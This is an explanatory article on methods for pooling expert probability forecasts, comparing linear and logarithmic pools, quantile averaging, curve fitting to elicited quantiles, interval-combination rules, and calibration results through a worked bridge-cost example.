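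The prior can matter a great deal. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, gives the example of two experts with independent evidence who both arrive at a probability of 25%. If they started from 50%, the combined probability should be 10%, because each found evidence against the event. If they started from 10%, it should be 50%, because each found evidence for it. Experts usually share part of their evidence, so most panels lie between Dietrich and List's two cases and suit weights that add up to between 1 and the number of experts.

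### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose the first construction contract comes in, and A and B agree that it points to a total cost of 18, with a standard error of 2. Each expert can update by Bayes' rule, multiplying their density by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence at each possible cost. A's mean rises to 14 and B's to 17.6. The analyst can pool these new forecasts or apply the same update to the old pool.

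| Rule | Mean if pooled, then updated | Mean if updated, then pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, weights of ½ | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Logarithmic pool, weights of 1 | 14.2 | 15.4 |
| Quantile average | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| Linear pool | 17.5 | 15.8 |

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating on shared evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating after. If the experts update first, each density includes the likelihood L, and pooling raises it to that expert's weight, so the pool contains L raised to the sum of the weights. This equals L only if the weights add up to 1. With two experts and weights of one each, updating before pooling counts the evidence twice. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, say that all multiplicative rules are externally Bayesian, but rules whose weights don't add up to 1 are not.

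Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that the logarithmic pool with weights adding up to 1 is the only externally Bayesian rule under certain regularity conditions. Dietrich and List point out that other rules qualify if the weights may depend on the forecasts in certain ways, and they do not find the technical conditions that exclude those rules compelling in themselves.

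One practical reason to want the property is that without it, someone could influence the group's forecast by choosing when to disclose a piece of evidence. Wallis reports that Genest and Zidek considered the property the most compelling reason for using the logarithmic pool.

Elkin and Pettigrew object with an example. Two equally expert forecasters disagree about whether a horse won yesterday's race, and then a newspaper reports that it did. The forecaster who thought this likely now has the better record, and should arguably get more weight. Updating a linear pool makes this adjustment. In the bridge example, the contract was much less surprising to B than to A, so updating the linear pool cuts A's weight from 50% to 3%, which is why the mean jumps to 17.5. Updating a logarithmic pool with fixed weights uses the contract to revise the forecast for the bridge, but not the weights of the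 experts. Keeping the weights fixed is reasonable if they rest on long records that one more observation would hardly change, but much less so if the analyst knew little about the experts to begin with.

### Merging outcomes

The linear pool has a different kind of consistency, called marginalisation. The analyst can merge several outcomes into one before or after pooling and get the same answer. Suppose the city only wants to know whether the bridge will cost more than 13. A gives this a probability of 6.7% and B gives it 77%. The linear pool gives 42%, whether the analyst averages these two probabilities or reads the answer off the pooled distribution. The logarithmic pool gives 33% if the analyst pools the two probabilities directly, but 24% if the analyst reads the answer off the pooled distribution.

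A logarithmic pool can change a probability on which everyone agrees. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, one forecaster gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6 and light rain 1/3, the other reverses these figures, and both give no rain a probability of 1/2. Pooling over the three outcomes raises the probability of no rain to 51.5%. The forecasters disagree about each kind of rain, and the geometric mean of two different probabilities is lower than their average, so rescaling the pooled probabilities to sum to 1 raises the probability of no rain.

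Dietrich and List note that marginalisation prevents a different sort of manipulation, in which someone changes the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. But unless a rule gives one expert all the weight, it cannot have both kinds of consistency while returning a single distribution and leaving unanimous forecasts unchanged. For a quantity such as a bridge's cost, an analyst who chooses the logarithmic pool should pool the full distributions once and derive every other probability from the result.

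### The veto problem

The logarithmic pool is a product, so if one expert gives a range of values zero probability, the pool does too. This veto is sometimes correct. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, the plain average gave an impossible result a probability of 12.5%, but the logarithmic pool gives it zero.

The veto is harder to defend if the zero comes from the analyst. As Cooke points out, geometric averaging requires complete distributions, so an analyst who has asked only for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles has to fill in the rest. A's quantiles of 6.7, 10 and 13.3 fit a normal distribution and a double exponential distribution equally well, but the double exponential has a sharper peak and longer tails. B gives a 16% chance that the bridge will cost more than 20. With weights of one half, the logarithmic pool puts that chance at 1 in 4,000 if the analyst uses the normal distribution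 for A, 1 in 70 if the analyst uses the double exponential, and zero if the analyst assumes that A's distribution stops before 20. The linear pool gives about 8% in all three cases.

Expert A said only that costs above 20 belong in the top 5%, so the pool's probability of a very expensive bridge depends mostly on a curve that the analyst picked, perhaps for convenience. Probabilities of zero are also a practical problem, and they made the method fail in a survey about AI timelines. Allard and colleagues suggest keeping every probability between 0.001 and 0.999, which also prevents the deadlock that arises when one source gives an event a probability of 0 and another gives it 1.

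### Each scoring rule has its own pool

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, link the choice of pool to the choice of score. In their example, a meteorologist equally trusts three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. Any proper score gives a forecaster one reward if the hurricane hits and another if it doesn't, and the gap between the two depends on the probability reported. The meteorologist averages the three models' gaps and reports the probability that would produce the average gap. Neyman and Roughgarden call this quasi-arithmetic pooling.

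Under the quadratic score, the gap is a linear function of the probability, so averaging the gaps averages the probabilities. This is the linear pool, which gives 35%. Under the logarithmic score, the gap is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the rule averages log odds. This is the logarithmic pool, which gives 31%.

The method guarantees the meteorologist the largest possible worst-case profit. Suppose the governor pays the meteorologist by the quadratic score, and the meteorologist pays each source a third of the quadratic score that its own forecast earns. If the meteorologist reports 35%, the profit is 0.13 whether or not the hurricane hits. Any other report would make the profit smaller in one of the two cases. If the payments use the logarithmic score instead, the best report is 31%, which gives a profit of 0.17 in both cases.

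This guarantee compares the pool with the average expert, so it doesn't show which pool will score best. Krüger also notes that the link between the logarithmic score and the logarithmic pool depends on the direction in which one measures the distance between forecasts. The logarithmic pool is the forecast that, if true, would make the experts least wrong on average. But the linear pool minimises the average loss that experts would expect from reporting the pool instead of their own forecasts, even under the logarithmic score. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a related theorem for a broad class of scores: if a group's forecast is not a linear pool under any weights, there is another forecast that every member expects to be more accurate. This is a good reason to use a linear pool when all the experts have to endorse the result.

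### Averaging odds or averaging probabilities

For a yes/no event, the logarithmic pool with equal weights adding up to 1 is the geometric mean of the experts' odds, which is equivalent to averaging their log odds. If one expert gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 10%, their odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1 to 95, so the pooled probability is 1.0%, compared with a plain average of 5.05%.

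Supporters of averaging odds object that the plain average nearly ignores the more confident expert. If the 0.1% became 0.01%, the average would fall only from 5.05% to 5.005%, even though the expert would be claiming evidence ten times stronger. The geometric mean of the odds would fall to 0.33%. This sensitivity is a weakness if the low figure is careless. An analyst who replaces a reported zero with 0.1% or 0.01% is also largely choosing the pooled forecast.

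*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against averaging log odds. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the others 25%. Averaging log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A commenter suggested rescaling the three figures to add up to 100%. The author replied that the probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two, which is the failure of marginalisation again.

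The post also justifies the plain average by the linear pool's usual assumption that one expert is right and the analyst can't tell which. Under that assumption, the probability for the pair above is 5.05%. A safeguard that costs 2% of the loss it would prevent is worth buying at 5.05% but not at 1.0%.

Another commenter offered a counterexample: nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The plain average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look worth buying. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 20 million. A further comment described a case with the same numbers and the opposite lesson. Nine people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a given genetic sequence from the length of the sequence alone, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.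 Someone who sees only the numbers can't tell the two cases apart.

One commenter simulated experts who all watch the same evidence accumulate but stop watching at different random times. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from those who had watched longest. Commenters also reported that averaging log odds did better on yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Averaging log odds is a reasonable default when experts' extreme probabilities reflect more evidence, but averaging probabilities is safer when an extreme probability may be a mistake or the experts hold rival theories.

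If the 10% is just a base rate that both experts started from, then the first expert has found strong evidence against the event and the second has found nothing. Neither average is right in that case. Allard and colleagues' formula counts the base rate only once and gives 0.1%.

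## How can a pool be built from only two or three quantiles per expert?

Quantile averaging needs only the quantiles that experts report. Suppose the city asks two engineers, D and E, how many days high winds will close the bridge in its first year. D gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 1, 3 and 20 days, and E gives 4, 12 and 60. Averaging the two engineers' values at each level gives 2.5, 7.5 and 40 days.

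The linear and logarithmic pools need a full probability distribution for each expert, so the analyst has to fill in what D left out. D gave a 5% chance of more than 20 days but didn't say how likely 40 days is.

### Fitting a family of curves

One way is to choose a family of distributions and find the member closest to the expert's answers. Jeremy Oakley and Tony O'Hagan's Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) uses this method. Oakley's *Expert elicitation* describes SHELF as a package of protocols and templates. According to the software guide *Getting Started with SHELF*, the program fits only the normal and the Student-t (a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal) if the analyst sets no limits on the quantity. If the analyst sets a lower limit, the program adds skewed families such as the gamma and the lognormal, in which the quantity's logarithm is normally distributed. If there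 is also an upper limit, it adds the beta.

The program fits each curve by minimising the sum of squared differences between the expert's probabilities and the curve's. In the guide's example, two experts give quartiles (25%, 50% and 75% quantiles) of 25, 30, 35 and 30, 35, 50. A normal curve fits the first expert's symmetric answers almost perfectly. For the second expert's skewed answers, *SHELF overview* lists errors of 0.0059 for a skewed version of the normal, 0.0061 for the lognormal, 0.0072 for the gamma and 0.0095 for the normal. These amount to typical misses of four to six percentage points at each quartile. The software uses the best-fitting curve by default, but the gap between the top two is too small to show which shape the expert had in mind.

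The method can fit badly when answers are as skewed as D's. The least-squares lognormal matches D's median of 3.0 days, but its 95% quantile is 9.5 days instead of 20. It gives a 0.3% chance of more than 20 days, where D gave 5%. That error is small in percentage points, so it adds little to the sum of squares, but it makes a long closure about 15 times less likely than D said. A lognormal that starts at 0.73 days instead of 0 passes through all three answers.

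Two quantiles determine a two-parameter curve exactly, so they leave no way to check whether that family of curves fits the expert's beliefs. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, ask security staff for a median and a 90% quantile of how often a control prevents an attack. They fit a beta curve to each pair of answers, since the quantity is a proportion between 0 and 1, and combine the curves in a linear pool to preserve the experts' disagreement. Their model then discards that disagreement by using only one number from the pool, the lowest of several means and medians.

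### The minimum-information distribution

Cooke's classical model avoids choosing a family. For each question, as Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, the analyst finds the smallest interval from L to U that contains every expert's quantiles, and the true answer if it is a calibration question. The analyst then extends it at both ends by a fraction k, usually 10%:

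L* = L − k × (U − L),
U* = U + k × (U − L).

The result is the intrinsic range. Within it, the analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly between neighbouring points: 5% between L* and the 5% quantile, 45% between the 5% quantile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5% between the 95% quantile and U*. This is equivalent to interpolating the cumulative distribution linearly between those points.

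Spreading probability evenly between an expert's quantiles gives the distribution that matches those quantiles while adding the least information relative to a uniform distribution over the range, which the classical model calls the background measure. Hanea and Nane prefer it because fitting a family of distributions adds information that may not match the expert's views. But the even spread is also a convention, and its effect on the tail depends on where the range ends.

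| Curve for D | 5% | 50% | 95% | Chance of more than 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, least squares | 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 0.01% |
| Gamma through the median and 95% quantile | 0.06 | 3 | 20 | 0.45% |
| Lognormal starting at 0.73 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1.4% |
| Minimum information, D alone | 1 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Minimum information, D and E on the panel | 1 | 3 | 20 | 2.8% |
| Minimum information, range from 0 to 365 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 4.7% |

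If D is the only expert, the range ends at 21.9 days, so a closure of more than 40 days has zero probability. When E joins the panel, the range extends to 65.9 days and the probability of more than 40 days under D's distribution rises to 2.8%, although D's answers have not changed. Hanea and Nane recommend natural limits where they exist, such as 0 and 100 for percentages. Here the natural limits would be 0 and 365 days, but using them spreads D's top 5% evenly up to a year-long closure, which D surely did not mean.

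Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, acknowledges that expert judgments constrain the tails poorly. The classical model therefore uses an information score that the tails hardly affect, which compares each expert's curve with the background measure. This score is adequate for weighting experts, but it doesn't help a city that needs to know how likely a 40-day closure is.

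The analyst can also use a log-uniform background, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the value, so that 20 to 40 days gets as much as 40 to 80. Cooke advises this when experts reason in orders of magnitude. Hanea and Nane suggest it when a panel's answers span more than four orders of magnitude, but add that the choice rests on experience, not theory. The choice of curve affects probabilities between the reported quantiles as well as beyond them. For E, whose median is 12 days and 95% quantile is 60, a uniform background gives a 24% chance of more than 40 days, a log-uniform one gives 16%, and a lognormal through E's three answers gives 11%.

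A shared range helps the logarithmic pool because every expert then gives some probability to every part of the range, so no expert can veto a value that a colleague considers possible.

### Answers given at different levels

Experts sometimes answer at different levels, as when one gives an 80% interval and another a 90% interval. Averaging their lower ends would mix a 10% quantile with a 5% quantile. To avoid this, the analyst can fit a curve to each expert's answers and read every curve at the same levels. SHELF allows this because it accepts a different set of probabilities for each expert.

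A normal distribution's 90% interval is 1.28 times as wide as its 80% interval. Suppose engineer F gives an 80% interval of 2 to 18 days for the closures. Stretching it by that factor around its midpoint gives −0.3 to 20.3 days, but the number of days can't be negative. Stretching it on a logarithmic scale gives 1.5 to 24.6 days. F gave no median, so we can't tell from the answer which interval is closer to F's view.

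Converting levels also assumes that F would have given a wider range if asked for 90%. People often don't, and experiments have found that their 50% and 80% intervals can be much the same. If F would give the same range at any level, the conversion widens it by an amount that depends on the shape of the normal curve, not on F's beliefs. This may happen to help if F is overconfident, but it is safer to ask every expert for the same levels.

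### Combining intervals without fitting curves

Analysts who have only one interval per expert often combine the endpoints directly, without fitting curves. Suppose five experts give these 90% intervals for the bridge's cost: 7 to 13, 9 to 23, 10 to 16, 12 to 15 and 4 to 30.

| Rule | Pooled interval |
|---|---|
| Average of the lower ends and of the upper ends | 8.4 to 19.4 |
| Median of each | 9 to 16 |
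| Envelope: lowest lower end, highest upper end | 4 to 30 |
| Quartiles: lower quartile of the lower ends, upper quartile of the upper ends | 7 to 23 |
| Average after dropping the outermost end on each side | 9.5 to 16.8 |
| Average after dropping the innermost end on each side | 7.5 to 21 |
| Linear pool of normal curves fitted to the intervals | 7.7 to 23.4 |

Averaging the endpoints of the experts' intervals is quantile averaging at two levels, so the width of the pooled interval also doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, a set of course notes, warns that a few intervals on a much larger scale can dominate the average, and proposes a mixture of fitted distributions instead.

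*Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (Park and Budescu, 2015) tested most of these rules on data from earlier experiments. In one experiment, 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students gave 90% intervals for ten general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Orinoco, and ten about economics and finance. The researchers drew 64 of these people at random, divided them into groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, pooled each group's intervals, and repeated this 100 times. Using the same 64 people at every group size separates the effect of pooling from that of having more information.

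The individuals were severely overconfident. Their 90% intervals contained the answer 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics. Averaging the endpoints or taking their medians improved coverage slowly as groups grew, but coverage never came close to 90%. Envelopes reached 100% but became very wide. The quartile rule did much better than averaging, and groups of four got most of the benefit. Trimming both ends of each set of endpoints also beat plain averaging. It beat trimming only the outermost endpoints too, which narrows a pooled interval that is already too narrow.

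A second dataset had 25 students' 80% intervals for 48 quantities, such as car prices. Neither averages nor medians got above 65% coverage, while the quartile rule reached 81.5% in groups of eight. The third dataset came from the stock-price experiment with accounting students, whose 90% intervals contained the price 82% of the time. Because these students were already close to calibrated, the quartile rule's coverage exceeded 90% in groups of four or more, and the median did best.

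Park and Budescu therefore recommend quartiles for highly overconfident judges and medians for mildly overconfident ones, and suggest the envelope for very small groups. The quartile rule worked because the lower and upper quartiles happened to widen the intervals by about as much as these judges needed, and an analyst has to know how overconfident a panel is to choose it. Most of the evidence is also about coverage, which the envelope can always raise. Park and Budescu compared interval scores, which penalise width, on two of the questions, and found that quartiles and medians scored best and the envelope worst.

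Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017), in *Combining Interval Forecasts*, similarly concluded from simulations and professionals' forecasts that the best rule depends on how overconfident the forecasters are and how dependent their errors are. Park and Budescu describe data from an earlier version of the work, in which 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm gave 90% intervals for five quantities one, two and three months ahead. With groups of up to 20, averages and medians stayed overconfident, while envelopes came close to 100% coverage. "Probability averaging", which fits a normal curve to each interval and pools the curves, reduced overconfidence significantly without overshooting 90% coverage as quickly as envelopes did.

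Park and Budescu's formula for probability averaging averages the experts' midpoints and variances but leaves out the distance between the midpoints. For the five experts above, it gives 7.0 to 20.8, while the full linear pool gives 7.7 to 23.4. An analyst who wants disagreement to widen the interval should use the full pool.

The envelope's midpoint also moved further from the truth as the brokerage groups grew, because one extreme endpoint can pull it away. Lyon, Wintle and Burgman (2015), in *Collective wisdom*, studied only this kind of error. Their meta-analysis, which covered 15 experiments by Park and Budescu's count, compared the midpoint of the pooled interval with the true value. Removing outliers and averaging the rest gave the most accurate estimates. More elaborate rules that weighted experts by the narrowness of their intervals or their stated confidence did no better. This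 result is a good reason to trim before choosing the centre of a pooled interval, but it doesn't show how wide the interval should be.

### From the answers to a pooled forecast

The analyst should start by checking that each expert's quantiles increase. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who answers 3 for both the 5% quantile and the median, and 10 for the upper quantile, which implies a 45% chance that the quantity is exactly 3. Equal quantiles are often a result of asking about counts. If an expert's median for the number of diseased reefs out of ten is one, the only smaller whole number is zero, and a 5% quantile of zero leaves a 5% chance of a negative number of reefs. Analysts sometimes add a tiny amount, such as 0.00000001, to separate equal answers so that the software accepts them. It is better to go back to the expert, because the 45% still lies in a tiny interval and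 a logarithmic pool with weights of one half would almost eliminate it.

The analyst next chooses the bounds, which must be the same for every expert if the minimum-information method is used. The analyst then fits a curve to each expert's answers and compares its quantiles with the ones the expert gave. This check would have exposed the poor lognormal fit for D, which gave 9.5 days where D had said 20. The analyst pools the curves only after this check, then reads off the pooled quantiles.

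Repeating the last few steps with a different curve shows how much the forecast depends on the fit. For D and E:

| Pool | 5% | 50% | 95% | Chance of more than 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 2.5 | 7.5 | 40 | 5% |
| Linear pool, lognormal curves | 1.2 | 6.7 | 44.2 | 6% |
| Linear pool, log-uniform background | 1.1 | 7.2 | 53.4 | 10% |
| Linear pool, uniform background | 1.2 | 9.1 | 55.8 | 13% |

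The three linear pools use the same six numbers, but the chance of a closure longer than 40 days is more than twice as high with the uniform background as with the lognormal curves. Most of the difference comes from the gap between E's median and 95% quantile. Asking E for a 75% quantile as well would reduce the difference. If the city's decision depends on whether the closure will last longer than 40 days, the analyst should ask both engineers directly for that probability.

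## Does a pool of calibrated experts stay calibrated?

A pool of calibrated experts does not stay calibrated if the experts know different things. Averaging their forecasts makes the centre more accurate, but neither linear pooling nor quantile averaging narrows the range to match. A linear pool's intervals are therefore too wide for its errors, and quantile averaging usually has the same fault to a smaller degree.

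### Two experts with shared and private knowledge

Suppose a bridge's cost, in millions of dollars, is C + X1 + X2 + noise. C is the part anyone can work out from the plans. X1 is the effect of the ground conditions, which expert 1 has surveyed, and X2 is the effect of wages, which expert 2 has negotiated. X1, X2 and the noise are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

Expert 1 knows C and X1 but not X2 or the noise, so the correct forecast for expert 1 is a normal distribution with mean C + X1 and variance 2. The correct forecast for expert 2 has mean C + X2 and the same variance. If both give these forecasts, both are calibrated, and each expert's 90% interval contains the cost 90% of the time.

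The average of their means is C + X1/2 + X2/2. It misses half of each private part and all of the noise, so its error has a variance of 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5, compared with 2 for each expert. The linear pool and quantile averaging both have this mean, as does the product of the two densities, but the three forecasts have different spreads:

- Quantile averaging keeps the experts' common variance of 2. So does the logarithmic pool with weights of one half, which gives the same forecast here.
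- The linear pool adds the experts' disagreement, (X1 − X2)²/4, which is 0.5 on average, so its average variance is 2.5.
- Multiplying the densities halves the variance to 1.

| | Variance of the forecast | Variance of its error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert | 2 | 2 | 90% | 0.798 |
| Linear pool | 2.5 on average | 1.5 | 96% | 0.708 |
| Quantile average | 2 | 1.5 | 94% | 0.695 |
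| Product of the densities | 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.697 |
| Someone who knows C, X1 and X2 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.564 |

All three pools are uncalibrated, but they still have a better CRPS than the calibrated experts. Krüger found much the same in a simulation with three forecasters, each of whom saw one of three parts of the outcome. The average CRPS was 1.05 for a single forecaster, 0.96 for the linear pool and 0.95 for quantile averaging, while someone who saw all three parts would have scored 0.68. The pools' advantage depended on the forecasters being about equally good. When one was about 30% more accurate than the others, that forecaster scored 1.01, better than the linear pool (1.09) or quantile averaging (1.08) with equal weights.

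### Why the linear pool is too wide

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that combining calibrated experts with a linear rule can only make calibration worse. The proof used Fourier analysis, but Gneiting and Ranjan later found a much shorter one based on the percentile at which the outcome falls.

In a linear pool, the outcome's percentile is the average of its percentiles in the experts' forecasts. For the two experts in the earlier sections, a cost of 12 is at A's 84th percentile and B's 16th, so it is at the pool's 50th. A calibrated expert's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. The average of two such percentiles has the same variance only if they are perfectly correlated, and because both are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they would then always be equal. If they differ, the variance of the average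 is below 1/12. The pool's percentiles then bunch in the middle, and their histogram has the hump that indicates forecasts that are too wide.

In the example, the correlation between the two experts' percentiles is 0.48, and the variance of the pool's percentile is 0.062. A cost falls outside the pool's 90% interval only if the experts' average percentile is below 5 or above 95, so both experts must place it in the lowest tenth of their distributions, or both in the highest tenth. Only 4% of costs fall outside the interval.

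Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem covers any number of experts and any positive weights. It requires only that each expert's percentiles range over the whole interval from 0 to 1 with a variance of 1/12, which is a weaker condition than full calibration. Their proof also shows that the variance of the pool's percentile never exceeds the largest variance among the experts' percentiles, so if every expert's forecast is too wide, no choice of weights can make a linear pool narrow enough. For example, suppose outcomes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and two experts give normal forecasts with the right mean but variances of 2 and 3. Any mixture of the two has a variance of at least 2.

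### How large the error is

Krüger measures the error by comparing the average penalty a forecast would receive if it were true with the penalty it actually receives. Krüger calls a forecast realistic if the two are equal on average, underconfident if the actual penalty is lower, and overconfident if it is higher. With squared error as the penalty, the expected penalty is the variance of the forecast.

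Disagreement between the experts raises the penalty expected under the pool's own forecast, because it widens the pool. It lowers the actual penalty by the same amount, because the linear pool's score is the average of the experts' scores minus their disagreement. If the experts are realistic, the gap between the two penalties is twice the average disagreement. In the example, the average disagreement is 0.5, so the pool's variance is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, its squared error is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the gap is 1.

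The same holds for every kernel score, including the CRPS, if disagreement is measured with that score. Under the CRPS, the disagreement in the example is 0.090. The linear pool's expected penalty is 0.888 and its actual penalty is 0.708.

Quantile averaging avoids the first of these effects. Disagreement doesn't add to its expected CRPS, which is the average of the experts' expected CRPS (0.798 in the example). But its actual CRPS is better than the experts' average if the outcome sometimes falls between their quantiles. Suppose two experts give medians of 10 and 16. If the cost is 20, the medians are 10 and 4 too low and their average, 13, is 7 too low, so averaging gains nothing. If the cost is 14, one median is 4 too low and the other 2 too high, so the errors partly cancel and the average is only 1 too low.

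Krüger proves that, for realistic experts whose quantiles sometimes fall on opposite sides of the outcome, quantile averaging is underconfident but has a lower expected CRPS than the linear pool. In the example, quantile averaging has an expected CRPS of 0.798 and an actual CRPS of 0.695, a gap of 0.103 compared with 0.179 for the linear pool. Quantile averaging is the better rule for calibrated experts, but its forecasts are still underconfident.

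Krüger also tested linear pools on real data. For exchange rates against the US dollar, the pools combined forecasts from ten models that differed only in how much past data they used. The pools were significantly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, but not for the euro or the yen. Pooled forecasts of US inflation showed no significant miscalibration. These results are consistent with the theorem, but they don't test it directly, because the individual forecasts may have been too wide or too narrow before pooling.

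### Stricter and looser kinds of calibration

An analyst could correct the spread in the example by giving the average of the two means a variance of 1.5. The 90% intervals would then contain the cost exactly 90% of the time. But someone with a long record could still exploit a fault in the forecast.

Suppose we measure costs from their long-run average, so that C also has a mean of 0, and that C has a variance of 1 across bridges. When the pooled forecast is centred on 3, the actual cost averages 4, because the pooled mean contains only half of X1 and half of X2. The missing halves tend to be positive when the pooled mean is high and negative when it is low.

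Forecasts are auto-calibrated if, for each distribution a forecaster issues, the outcomes on the occasions when it is issued follow that distribution. A user who knows only the forecast then has no reason to adjust it. The corrected pool is not auto-calibrated, because a user who sees a forecast centred on 3 should expect 4.

The "unfocused" forecaster from the earlier simulation, which mixed the correct distribution with one centred a unit away, also fails it. When the two halves of its forecast are centred on 2 and 3, the half centred on 2 is the correct one 92% of the time, because the true centre is usually close to 0.

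According to Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, auto-calibration is the strongest kind of calibration that depends only on the forecast and the outcome. It is difficult to check except for yes/no events, where the analyst can collect all the occasions on which the forecaster said 30%. A forecaster may never issue the same full distribution twice, so analysts use weaker tests such as coverage and percentile histograms. Resin and colleagues warn that a forecast can pass one of these tests while being far from auto-calibrated.

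The quantile average of auto-calibrated forecasts is not auto-calibrated either, if the outcome sometimes falls between the experts' quantiles. Krüger proves this using the result on underconfidence. An auto-calibrated forecast is always realistic, because the outcomes follow the distribution used to compute its expected penalty. The quantile average is underconfident, so it can't be auto-calibrated.

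Marginal calibration is looser than auto-calibration, requiring only that the average of all the distributions a forecaster issues match the long-run distribution of outcomes. A forecaster who always issues that long-run distribution is marginally calibrated. So is one who draws a few past outcomes at random each time and uses their distribution as the forecast, although these forecasts are not auto-calibrated.

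The linear pool preserves marginal calibration, because if several forecasts each match the record on average, their average does too. Krüger credits Ryan Tibshirani with proving that quantile averaging does not preserve it. The example shows why. When C varies as above, the costs of many bridges have a variance of 4.

| | Variance of the centres | Average variance of each forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
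| Each expert | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Linear pool | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Quantile average | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

Each distribution from the quantile average is wider than its forecast errors warrant, yet together the distributions understate how much costs vary between bridges. The linear pool matches the overall variation in costs, but its 90% intervals contain the actual cost 96% of the time. Marginal calibration is therefore a poor guide to whether an individual interval has the right width.

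### No set of experts makes the linear pool exactly right

The theorems so far leave open whether a linear pool could be exactly right for some unusual panel. Gneiting and Ranjan show that it can't. They call a pooling rule coherent if there is at least one possible situation in which

- each expert gives the correct distribution for the evidence they have,
- the experts' forecasts sometimes differ, and
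- the rule returns the correct distribution given all the forecasts.

This is a different use of the word from the common one, in which coherent probabilities are those that obey the rules of probability.

No linear pool that gives every expert a positive weight is coherent. If one were, each expert would give the correct distribution for their evidence and so be calibrated. The pool would then be too wide, by the argument about percentiles. But a coherent pool is the correct distribution given all the forecasts, so it must be calibrated and cannot be too wide.

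Krüger's result implies that quantile averaging isn't coherent either if the outcome sometimes falls between the experts' quantiles. A coherent rule would produce an auto-calibrated forecast, but under that condition the quantile average of auto-calibrated forecasts isn't auto-calibrated.

Gneiting and Ranjan themselves say that coherence has limited practical relevance, because experts hardly ever give the distribution their evidence supports. A pooling rule may therefore work well for real experts even if it is wrong for every panel of ideal ones.

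### How much the experts know separately

The example's results depend on how much private information the experts have. If X1 and X2 each have variance v instead of 1, and the noise variance stays at 1, each expert's forecast has variance 1 + v and the error of the averaged mean has variance 1 + v/2. The pooled forecast has variance 1 + v under quantile averaging, 1 + 1.5v on average under the linear pool, and (1 + v)/2 when the densities are multiplied.

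| Variance of each private part | Variance of the error | Linear pool | Quantile average | Product of the densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

As the private components shrink to nothing, the experts' forecasts become identical, and the linear pool and the quantile average both become exactly calibrated. Multiplying the forecasts makes the result too narrow, because multiplication counts the same evidence twice, and its 90% intervals then contain the cost only 76% of the time. When the private components are large, multiplication has nearly the right variance for its error, but quantile averaging and the linear pool are much too wide.

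The two averages therefore lose calibration because the experts hold different private information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues that linear rules face a trade-off that involves giving too little weight to private information, so the common explanation that averaging is weak because it counts shared information too many times is not entirely accurate. In the example, averaging the means correctly counts C once but gives each private part only half weight. Adding the means would count each private part in full but count C twice.

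### When the experts are overconfident

If each expert gives a variance of 1 instead of the correct 2, their 90% intervals contain the cost only 76% of the time. Their means don't change, so the averaged mean still has an error variance of 1.5.

| | Variance of the forecast | Variance of its error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert | 1 | 2 | 76% | 0.818 |
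| Linear pool | 1.5 on average | 1.5 | 88% | 0.701 |
| Quantile average | 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.697 |
| Product of the densities | 0.5 | 1.5 | 66% | 0.729 |

The linear pool's variance is now right on average, because the experts' disagreement happens to add as much variance as they left out. This added variance made the pool worse for calibrated experts, but it improves calibration here. The pool's coverage is still slightly below 90% because the added width varies, and when the two experts agree, the pool is as overconfident as the quantile average.

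Hora found the same reversal in a constructed example and in data from experts in a large risk study. An equally weighted linear pool of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that. One likely reason is that a few experts already supply most of the disagreement. If experts' means are independent draws from one distribution, the expected variance among n of them is 1 − 1/n of that distribution's variance, which is half for two experts and 80% for five. Gneiting and Ranjan say the pool's extra width helps explain why linear pools have often succeeded in practice, where individual forecasts are frequently too narrow.

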